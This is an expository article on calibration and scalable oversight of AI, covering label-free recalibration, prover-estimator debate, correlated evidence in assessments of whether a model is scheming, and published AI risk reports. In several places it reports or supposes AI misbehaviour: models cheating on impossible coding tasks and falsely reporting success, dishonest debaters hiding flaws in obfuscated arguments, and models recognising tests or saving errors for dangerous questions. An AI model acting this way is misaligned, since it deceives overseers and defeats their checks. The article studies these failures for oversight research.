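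A student model that closely imitates its teacher always has a similar average bias, even where the ECE behaves erratically. Suppose both models give probabilities for the same claims about law, and the teacher's are 15 points too high on average. If the student's probabilities never differ from the teacher's by more than 5 points, they are at least 10 points too high on average. Within any group of these claims, the student's average bias is also within 5 points of the teacher's.

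Yao and colleagues tested small models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families, which are now very old. Each model had to predict which of two replies to a prompt people had judged more harmless. Each teacher learned from 4,000 human choices and then labelled another 4,000 pairs to train the student. Larger students tended to be worse calibrated. As the teacher's size increased, the student's expected calibration error first fell and then rose. Yao and colleagues suggest a trade-off, in which a larger teacher may be worse calibrated but closer to the student.

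Training students for longer on labels from the smallest teachers, whose ECEs were only 0.049 and 0.042, brought the students' calibration closer to the teachers' but also lowered their accuracy. The largest GPT-2 model became less accurate than the smallest one, which had taught it. An overseer who wants a student to copy a well-calibrated teacher may therefore lose some of the knowledge that only the student has. The correct answers in this experiment were themselves human preferences, so even a perfectly calibrated student would have been predicting approval.

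### Correcting one model with another

A weak model can also improve a strong model's confidence estimates without teaching it any answers. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a strong but badly calibrated model, the primary, and a weaker but calibrated one, the reference. Suppose the primary gives each claim in group A a 10% chance of being true and each claim in group B, which is the same size, a 70% chance, while the reference gives every claim 50%. If the reference is calibrated, half of the claims are true. The primary's average is only 40%, so its estimates must be too low for at least one group.

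Nobody knows whether the error is in group A, group B or both. The smallest adjustment that removes the contradiction, in squared distance, raises both numbers by 10 points, to 20% and 80%. This lowers the Brier score by 0.01 however the true claims are divided between the groups:

| True claims in A | True claims in B | Brier score at 10% and 70% | Brier score at 20% and 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0.05 | 0.04 |
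| 20% | 80% | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.65 | 0.64 |

The gain is certain, but the overseer can infer little from it about the final quality, and without labels she cannot tell which row she is in. The adjusted confidence is perfectly calibrated in the second row. In the last row it is off by 80 points in both groups, and she would do far better to use the reference's constant 50%.

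Kong and colleagues call two models mutually calibrated if some possible set of outcomes would make both calibrated. Their main theorem is that some change to the primary's probabilities is sure never to hurt and can sometimes help, if and only if the two models are not mutually calibrated. Two models can have equal average predictions without being mutually calibrated. Suppose the primary gives 10% to group A and 90% to an equal-sized group B, and the reference gives 60% to A and 40% to B. Both average 50%, but no set of outcomes makes both right about either group.

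In economics, the same condition determines whether an outsider can make money from two people's conflicting beliefs. In the first example, a trader could buy a ticket that pays $1 if a claim is true from the primary, at 10 cents for claims in group A and 70 cents for those in group B, and sell it to the reference for 50 cents. Ignoring the tiny margin needed to make the trade favorable by each side's own estimate, she gains 40 cents on each claim in group A and loses 20 cents on each in group B, so her average profit is 10 cents, whichever claims are true.

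The general method works as follows:

1. Run both models on the same unlabelled questions and record how often each pair of statements occurs.
2. Find every set of success rates, one for each statement the primary makes, that is possible if the reference is calibrated.
3. Choose the set closest to the primary's own statements, and replace each statement by the corresponding rate.

For the Brier score, "closest" means the smallest average squared distance, and other scores use their own measures of distance. Once the replacements are fixed, the overseer no longer needs to run the reference.

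The proof for the Brier score is a version of Pythagoras's theorem. The expected score is again a squared distance, here from the true success rates, plus a remainder that relabelling the statements cannot change. The possible sets of rates in step 2 form a convex region, meaning that any mixture of two of them is also possible. The true rates lie somewhere in this region and the primary's statements lie outside it. For the nearest point of a convex region, geometry gives

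distance²(primary, truth) ≥ distance²(primary, nearest point) + distance²(nearest point, truth).

Moving to the nearest point therefore lowers the expected score by at least the square of the distance moved, which is 0.1² = 0.01 in the example. For the other direction of the theorem, if the models are mutually calibrated, the primary could already be calibrated, and then any change to its statements would make the expected score worse.

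The adjustment depends on the reference being calibrated on the specific questions being answered. If only 45% of the claims in the first example are true, the adjustment does not improve the Brier score. If 40% are true, the primary's average was already correct, and the adjustment raises the Brier score by 0.01. Kong and colleagues also prove a guarantee for references that are slightly off, but it is cautious. In this example, it applies only if the reference is within a quarter of a percentage point of the truth, although direct calculation shows that any error below 5 points still yields an improvement.

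They tested the method on three open models with about 8 billion parameters. For each, the reference was the base model, trained only to predict text, and the primary was the version its developer had trained further to follow instructions. This further training usually makes a model more accurate but overconfident. The table shows the ECE on MMLU-Redux, a cleaned-up version of the MMLU exam, and on CommonsenseQA. Temperature scaling, in the last column, is a standard method that uses correct labels to rescale all of a model's confidences by one number.

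| Model and test | Reference | Primary before | Primary after | Temperature scaling with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, MMLU-Redux | 0.031 | 0.127 | 0.035 | 0.043 |
| LLaMA-3.1, MMLU-Redux | 0.021 | 0.253 | 0.134 | 0.036 |
| Ministral-3, MMLU-Redux | 0.053 | 0.166 | 0.022 | 0.045 |
| Qwen3, CommonsenseQA | 0.061 | 0.136 | 0.064 | 0.027 |
| LLaMA-3.1, CommonsenseQA | 0.036 | 0.210 | 0.105 | 0.047 |
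| Ministral-3, CommonsenseQA | 0.135 | 0.169 | 0.057 | 0.111 |

Calibration error fell by 47% to 87%, and accuracy stayed the same or rose very slightly. The method beat temperature scaling in half of the cases, even though it used no labels. It performed worst with LLaMA, whose base model assigned low confidence to unusually many answers and so provided less information. A dummy reference that spread its probability evenly over randomly ordered options helped much less than the real ones, so the gains came mostly from information in the base models. On CommonsenseQA, Ministral's base model was poorly calibrated, yet the adjusted primary model was better calibrated than either original. A flawed reference can evidently be good enough, although the theorem does not guarantee it.

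On exam questions, an overseer can check the premise with relatively few labelled questions. In eight of nine combinations of model and test, fewer than 200 on average were enough to show that the base model was better calibrated than the primary, and the ninth took 750. This check ranks the two models but does not show that the reference is calibrated. On uncheckable questions, she cannot even rank them. She could argue that base models have been well calibrated on many exams, but that again infers calibration on uncheckable tasks from calibration on checkable ones, so the method has only moved the problem from the primary to the reference. In the first example, knowing that the reference's constant 50% is calibrated just means knowing that half of the claims are true.

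### Shared errors

If the primary and the reference both give 80% to every claim in a set, they are mutually calibrated, because 80% of the claims could be true. The method then changes nothing, even if only half the claims are true. Kong and colleagues' pairs of models are especially vulnerable to this problem because each primary was developed from its reference. If the shared part of their training introduced a false belief, both models probably hold it with similar confidence.

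The same difficulty arises when an overseer counts how often several judges agree. Suppose two judges answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. They are both right on 64% of the questions and both wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%, and 94% of their agreed answers are right. If they instead make the same errors, they agree on every question, and 80% of their agreed answers are right. Judges who make the same errors would also agree on every question if each were right only 30% of the time.

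A third judge helps only if the errors are independent. If three independent judges are each right 80% of the time, any two agree on 68% of the questions and all three agree on 52%. An overseer who knows that the judges are independent and better than chance can work out their 80% accuracy from those rates. But if all three repeat the same popular mistake on a fifth of the questions, and are independent and right about 72% of the time on the rest, the agreement rates are still 68% and 52%, while each judge is right on only 58% of all the questions. The overseer could not tell the two cases apart from agreement rates, however many more unlabelled questions the judges answered.

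Disagreement between judges is more informative than agreement, because when two judges give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong. Christiano and colleagues would use this by training many reporters with different data and penalties, and treating an action as problematic if any of them reports tampering. They reason that a reporter that does well in training but fails later has most likely learned to simulate people, so an alarm that no person would have raised deserves attention even if only a minority of reporters raise it. The approach still needs at least one reporter to notice each problem, and it fails if training rewards any reporter for raising alarms. An alarm gives an overseer a reason to stop, but the absence of alarms does not show how likely the reporters are to be right.

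## What scalable oversight can do with calibrated probabilities

An overseer who receives an answer with a stated probability has to accept it or escalate it, for example by paying an expert to check it. Suppose she gains 1 point by accepting a right answer and loses 2 by accepting a wrong one. Escalating gains nothing on balance, because the expert costs as much as the answer is worth. If an answer has a chance p of being right, accepting it is worth

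p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2

points on average, so she should accept it if p is above two thirds and escalate it otherwise.

If the AI's confidence is calibrated and the overseer knows nothing else about the answers, no rule does better than relying on that confidence. Usually, though, she has read the answers and formed her own opinion, and then calibrated confidence can mislead her.

### Combining the AI's confidence with the overseer's

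Suppose she marks each of 1,000 answers as doubtful or convincing before she sees the AI's confidence. Each cell of the table covers 250 answers and shows the fraction that are right.

| Her own view | AI states 60% | AI states 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Doubtful | 70% | 60% |
| Convincing | 50% | 100% |

The AI's confidence is perfectly calibrated over all the answers. Her own opinion is also informative, since 75% of the answers she finds convincing are right, compared with 65% of those she finds doubtful. But among the doubtful answers, those with higher AI confidence are right less often. Her best rule is to accept convincing answers when the AI's confidence is 80%, accept doubtful answers when it is 60%, and escalate the rest, which earns 275 points. Few people would think of accepting a doubtful answer because the AI was less confident in it. If she uses a monotone rule, under which more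 confidence from her or the AI never makes her less willing to accept, she can earn at most 250 points.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, prove that infinitely many such cases exist. They wanted to explain an earlier finding that people sometimes decide better with uncalibrated probabilities. They propose multicalibrating the AI's confidence on groups defined by the decision-maker's own confidence. In the example, this changes the AI's confidence levels of 60% and 80% to 70% and 60% for doubtful answers, and to 50% and 100% for convincing ones. The overseer can then earn the full 275 points by accepting every answer with confidence above two thirds, so it is now optimal for her to trust the AI more as its confidence rises.

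With real data the confidence is only approximately multicalibrated. If it is α/2-multicalibrated on these groups, then with the payoffs above, some monotone rule earns within 4α points per answer of the best rule, which earns 0.275. At α = 0.01 she might lose up to 0.04 points per answer by using that monotone rule. At α = 0.05 she might lose up to 0.2, most of what she could earn.

The method needs only one group for each level of the overseer's confidence, so it requires far fewer labels than a large collection of groups would. The overseer has to record her opinion before the AI gives its final confidence, which depends on that opinion.

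Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez also studied four tasks in which a program advised human experts. People trusted the program more as its confidence rose, and they tended to decide better on tasks where its confidence was aligned with their own. This evidence supports the theory only weakly, because it comes from comparing different tasks. A randomised comparison of aligned and unaligned confidence on the same task would be more convincing.

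On uncheckable questions, the overseer has no labels to calibrate the groups with. She could reuse the corrections from checkable questions, but she would have to assume that "convincing" means the same thing for both kinds of question.

### Why hedging did not help

A stated confidence helps an overseer only if it gives her information she lacks. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested this by rewriting the explanations language models give for their answers. Raters judged whether each answer was right, first without the explanation and then with it.

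Their score splits right and wrong answers by whether the rater had judged them correctly without the explanation, then averages the raters' accuracy over the four groups. If a model is right 90% of the time, a rater who accepts every answer has 90% accuracy but scores only 0.5, the same as guessing.

For the hedging test, Zhu and colleagues ranked answers by the model's confidence, measured in three ways, including the confidence it stated. They then rewrote the least confident explanations to sound uncertain, varying the share from none to all. If low confidence had identified the wrong answers, the raters should have done best at some share in between. In most settings, the raters did best when the researchers hedged all the explanations or none of them, and the gain was typically below 0.02.

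This does not contradict the theorem about aligned confidence, because multicalibration cannot add information that a confidence score lacks. The test also measured how readers respond to uncertain wording, whereas an overseer with a numerical threshold can ignore the wording's tone. The raters were three language models. In a separate study to validate these raters, 19 students correctly judged 83.6% of answers without explanations and 80.9% with explanations.

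Adding outside information worked better. On mathematics problems, Zhu and colleagues had a model compare each explanation with other attempts at the same problem and point out inconsistencies, which raised the score by 0.02 to 0.08. This did not work reliably on factual questions, but having a stronger model check the individual claims and flag doubtful ones raised the score on those questions by 0.03 to 0.09.

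More capable models tended to score lower, mainly because their wrong answers were harder to spot. Training one small model on human preferences made its errors even harder to spot. After the training, raters who read the explanations rejected 60% of the wrong mathematics answers they had first accepted, down from 72%. An overseer who relies on explanations may therefore catch fewer errors as models improve, unless something else alerts her to them.

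### Prover-estimator debate

In debate, two AIs argue about an answer in front of a human judge. In recursive debate, one AI splits its claim into smaller claims, and its opponent picks one to challenge. They repeat this until they reach a claim that a person can judge.

A dishonest debater can exploit the splitting of a claim into smaller claims. Suppose it claims that a number with hundreds of digits is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both AIs can quickly test the number and see that the claim is false. But the dishonest debater can divide the smaller numbers into ranges and claim that no range contains a factor. To identify which of these claims is false, the opponent would have to find a factor, which is not feasible for a number this large. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it also arose in experiments with people.

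*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate between two models. The prover answers a yes-or-no question and breaks down its argument. The estimator only assigns probabilities, so it can express uncertainty instead of having to name the flaw in the argument.

1. The prover gives its answer, and the estimator states the probability that the true answer is yes.
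2. The prover predicts whether this probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator assigns a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A random draw from these probabilities makes each subclaim provisionally true or false, and a fixed rule works out what that implies for the original claim. The prover gains at the estimator's expense if the result differs from the earlier probability in the predicted direction, and loses if it differs in the other.
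5. The prover chooses one subclaim, and the two models repeat steps 2 to 4 on it for a fixed number of rounds.
6. In the last round, a person judges the small piece that remains, and this verdict replaces the random draw.

Suppose the prover correctly claims that a program works, but the estimator gives this a 20% chance. The prover predicts that 20% is too low and splits the claim into three parts, all of which must work. If the estimator gives each part an independent 90% chance, the implied chance for the whole program is 0.9³, or about 73%. The prover then gains 0.53 on average, before the round is weighted. To avoid this loss, the estimator must give at least one part too low a chance. The prover can choose that part and repeat the process until the estimator either gives inconsistent probabilities or loses when a person checks the last piece. Each round is weighted more heavily than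 the one before, so late gains outweigh early losses.

Suppose the prover obfuscates by making ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither model can tell which one. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is most likely true, so the estimator's probability is off by only 10 points. If the prover repeats this in the next round, the error shrinks to about 1 point. The prover therefore gains very little from an argument whose flaw neither model can find.

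### Where outcome indistinguishability enters

The proof has to show that an estimator can always counter a dishonest prover without needing vastly more computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues do this with outcome indistinguishability, the earlier requirement that no test in a given class can distinguish real outcomes from simulated ones. Here each test is a small program that can query the prover, so it represents one way the prover might notice that the estimator's probabilities are wrong.

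The construction resembles the multicalibration algorithm. It starts by giving every combination of subclaims the same probability. If some test can distinguish between draws from these probabilities and the true answers by at least δ, the construction shifts the probabilities to reduce the difference and repeats the check. With q subclaims per round, it stops after a number of steps proportional to 2^q/δ². Each step adds a small piece to the estimator, so the finished estimator is not too much larger than the prover.

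The prover's reward in each round is one of these tests. If no test can gain more than δ, the prover's expected reward is less than 2δ per round, however it argues. The rest of its reward is a small initial amount that depends on how often its answers are right.

Nobody could run this construction, because every step needs the true answers. It proves only that a good estimator exists. Developers would have to train the two models against each other and hope that ordinary training produces one.

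The guarantee applies once neither model can gain much by changing its strategy, assuming the prover commits first and the estimator responds. The prover then answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly, which is more than 95% when ε = 0.01. The 5ε consists of 2ε for questions where an honest prover's argument may fail, ε for the estimator's imperfection and 2ε for imperfect training.

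### What the guarantee assumes

An honest prover can win only with a stable argument, one whose conclusion is not too sensitive to errors in any of its parts. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is misjudged with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. The 2026 version of the paper corrects this definition because the one in an earlier preprint led to an error in the main theorem.

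Suppose a conclusion requires ten subclaims, all of which are true. An estimator could assign an 80% probability to exactly one of them being false, with each equally likely to be the false one, and 20% to all of them being true. Its probability for each subclaim is then 92%, only 8 points too low, but its probability for the conclusion is 20%, which is 80 points too low. This argument has ρ = 10. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast it with a scientific question decided by the majority of studies, where two thirds of the studies find that a drug works. A quarter of those would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is only 4, however many studies there are.

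Developers need roughly ρ^d debates to get a useful training signal from d rounds. If the prover halves a million-step proof each round, the debate takes 20 rounds with ρ = 2, so developers would need about as many debates as the proof has steps. If every claim depends on a majority of five true subclaims, ρ is 5/3, and about 100 debates are enough for nine rounds, which can cover nearly two million pieces. The method therefore suits conclusions that rest on many overlapping pieces of evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean instead.

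If the only arguments available are unstable, the protocol rejects them even when they are correct. This makes the protocol less useful but does not let a dishonest prover win.

The prover must also be able to produce the correct answers to its subclaims. In the example with five subclaims, the 95% guarantee requires both this condition and stability to hold on all but about 6 questions in 100,000.

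The estimator's computing needs could be a serious obstacle. The proof's upper limit grows as

q × 2^(3q) × n × d² × ρ^(2(d+1)) / ε²,

where n is the length of the question in bits. In the same example, that is about 4 × 10¹⁵ calls to the prover for each bit of the question, leaving out constants. A trained estimator may need far less, but nobody has proved that it will.

Finally, the person must judge the last piece correctly. The theorem defines the right answer as the one that follows from human judgements on such pieces, so if people are systematically wrong about them, even two perfectly trained debaters will converge on the wrong answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave this problem open.

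### No record from other tasks

In prover-estimator debate, the models argue about the questions the overseer wants answered, and a person judges small pieces of those arguments. The overseer therefore does not rely on calibration results from checkable tasks, and she does not have to assume that the AI treats checkable and uncheckable questions alike.

This is compatible with the two-worlds argument, in which every uncheckable question has opposite answers in two worlds that look the same to the overseer. If human judgements on the pieces settle a claim, it can be true in one world and false in the other only if at least one of those judgements differs, and the overseer could detect the difference by checking that piece. Debate therefore helps with questions that are too large to check in full but consist of checkable parts. A forecast for 2060 has no such parts, although people can still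 check the reasoning behind it.

The estimator's probabilities also meet a weaker standard than calibration. They only have to be accurate enough that this prover cannot exploit their errors on average. If neither model has learned that a chemical reaction is dangerous, the estimator can give it a 5% chance of causing an explosion, and the prover will have no basis for challenging that estimate.

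Developers can get some evidence of success without labels. If the prover's average reward is lower than an honest prover's should be, something has gone wrong. But a high reward is reassuring only if the estimator is well trained, because a dishonest prover can also get a high reward against a weak estimator. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating the estimator several times for every update to the prover.

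### When one error is catastrophic

A guarantee that 99% of answers are right can be very useful when mistakes are small and reversible. If an AI reviews 10,000 routine bug fixes, the overseer can plan for about 100 mistakes. Training rewards can also tolerate some errors, because a model learns from their average. It is different when a single mistake can do irreparable harm. If each decision has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake in 100 decisions is

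1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Independence might also be too optimistic, because a model that wanted to cause harm could save its errors for the few dangerous questions.

Calibrated confidence is not enough by itself when a wrong answer could do great harm. If a wrong answer does a million times as much harm as a right one does good, the overseer should accept an answer only when its chance of being right is above about 99.9999%. To confirm that such answers are wrong less than once in a million, she would have to check about 3 million of them at random and find no errors. She could instead train and test the model only on dangerous questions, so that the calibration guarantee applies to those specifically, but a 1% error rate among them would still be far too high.

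An overseer can rely on guarantees that hold on average for most of the work and require separate safeguards for irreversible actions. For example, an AI that manages a chemical plant could adjust temperatures within safe limits by itself, while a mechanical valve prevents an explosion whatever the AI does. Deploying a much more capable AI is harder to safeguard this way, because deployment may be impossible to undo and its safety may depend on how the AI itself behaves.

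### Training on checkable work

Debate is one way to train models for work that people cannot judge. Another is to train them on a wide range of checkable tasks and hope that the skills and habits they learn carry over. Some researchers expect this to work as the range of tasks grows. The transfer experiments give this view some support, since training on mathematics problems improved a small model's calibration on questions about obscure facts, though its remaining error was very large. Models have also become good at writing, which has no precise standard of correctness.

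Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, doubt that this shows much. They distinguish tasks that lack a precise standard from tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. People can usually tell good writing from bad, so they can train models on writing tasks directly. They are much worse at judging, for instance, whether a set of experiments shows that a future AI will behave safely.

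A developer who wants a model to do this second kind of work can train it on a proxy, an easier task that seems to need the same skill. For example, if the real task is to design an experiment that reveals whether an AI is honest, the proxy might be to predict the results of existing honesty tests. But a model could become excellent at the proxy by learning the flaws of those tests, and its experiments would then repeat them. The developer has to evaluate the model on the real task to find out whether its skill carries over, and if she could do that reliably, she would have little need for the proxy.

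As with the two worlds, this argument does not show that generalisation fails. A developer with a well-tested theory of how models generalise could predict success without measuring it. She can also use stand-ins, such as research questions settled since the model's training data ended, or questions that are beyond her non-expert testers but that experts can judge. Good results on many different stand-ins would be real evidence of generalisation, but they would all come from questions that somebody could settle.

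Training on checkable work has not made recent models reliable when the work becomes too hard, which gives some reason for caution. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on impossible coding tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Newer models have since replaced both. People caught these failures because they knew the tasks were impossible. A false report of success would be harder to recognise on a task that might be possible.

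Much of the disagreement is about what happens after a mistake. In most sciences, later experiments expose false conclusions. People who expect broad training to generalise can point out that developers may correct its failures in the same way. Bowkis and colleagues reply that relying on later correction is unsafe when judging whether a very capable AI is aligned, because the first clear evidence of an error could be a catastrophe.

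### Correlated evidence

Bowkis and colleagues are especially worried about overall safety assessments, which estimate the probability that the next AI is not scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). Such an assessment combines many studies, and its estimate can be badly overconfident even if each study is sound.

Suppose ten studies test a new model and all ten are reassuring. Each had an 80% chance of being reassuring if the model is not scheming and a 40% chance if it is, so each doubles the odds against scheming. If the odds start out even and the studies are independent, the ten results raise the odds to 1,024 to 1, or about a 0.1% chance of scheming.

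But suppose all ten rely on the assumption that the model cannot recognise a test, and there is a 10% chance that this is false. If it is false, a scheming model passes as often as an honest one. The probability of ten reassuring results is then

- 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107 if the model is not scheming, and
- 0.9 × 0.4¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.011 if it is.

The odds against scheming are now about 10 to 1, so the chance of scheming is about 9%, more than 90 times the first estimate. More studies with the same weakness could never bring the chance below 1 in 11.

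A calibration test on single studies would hardly reveal that an assessor ignores the shared assumption. After one study, she would put the chance of scheming at 33%, when the correct figure is 35%. Her error becomes large only when she combines the results of multiple studies.

AIs that do research could make such errors more common. Copies of one model share their training and therefore many of their blind spots, and they can produce far more studies than people can compare. They may also make mistakes that a human reviewer would not think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI that saves a test in a file called "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

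They also doubt that existing oversight protocols can combine correlated evidence. Prover-estimator debate partly addresses this, because the estimator assigns probabilities to combinations of subclaims, so its estimates can reflect that several are likely to be false together. However, the protocol relies on a fixed rule that determines the conclusion once the truth of every subclaim is known. Ten studies of whether a model is scheming do not come with such a rule, because even if all their findings are true, someone still has to judge how strongly they support a conclusion.

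### A probability judgement that nobody can score

AI companies already publish safety assessments of this kind. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk that the company's deployed models would contribute to a catastrophe through misaligned actions as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic had raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" by August 2026, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a blog post on the company's latest assessment.

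Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) breaks its argument into claims with verbal probabilities. One is that severe, undetected misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". Four claims support it, based on experience with earlier models, deliberately adversarial training, the training of the current models and an alignment assessment. Anthropic rates such misalignment "unlikely" in two of these claims and "somewhat unlikely" in the other two. The conclusion is stronger than any of the four, so it depends on how independent they are. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which could weaken several of these claims at once.

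Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as fairly lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

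The reviewers and the company therefore reached the same rating but trusted the evidence to different degrees, and events are unlikely to show who was right. The absence of a catastrophe would be almost as likely if the risk were 5% as if it were 0.1%. Showing with 95% confidence that the average risk is below 5% would take 59 comparable deployments without a catastrophe. Each deployment would risk a catastrophe, and the models would change over that period. No one can compute a Brier score for the rating either, because "low" does not specify a probability.

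Agreement about the overall rating is also a poor guide to the risk from future models, because the rating does not show why the risk is low. A risk that is low because models are not very capable may rise with the next model, whereas one that is low because alignment training is effective might stay low.

An assessor can test parts of the argument by planting known misbehaviour and counting how much of it the company's monitoring catches, or by asking the company to forecast how many incidents it will find in the next six months. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A record of a company's forecasts would show whether its probabilities are calibrated on the questions that resolve, but estimating the chance of catastrophe would still require judgement.

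Even claims about what models can do now may be hard to settle. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive non-public data, again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for speeding up AI research.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects that companies do not make structured claims about risk that can be "cleanly verified or falsified", and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control. Companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether training has made the models safer or taught them to do well on the benchmarks.
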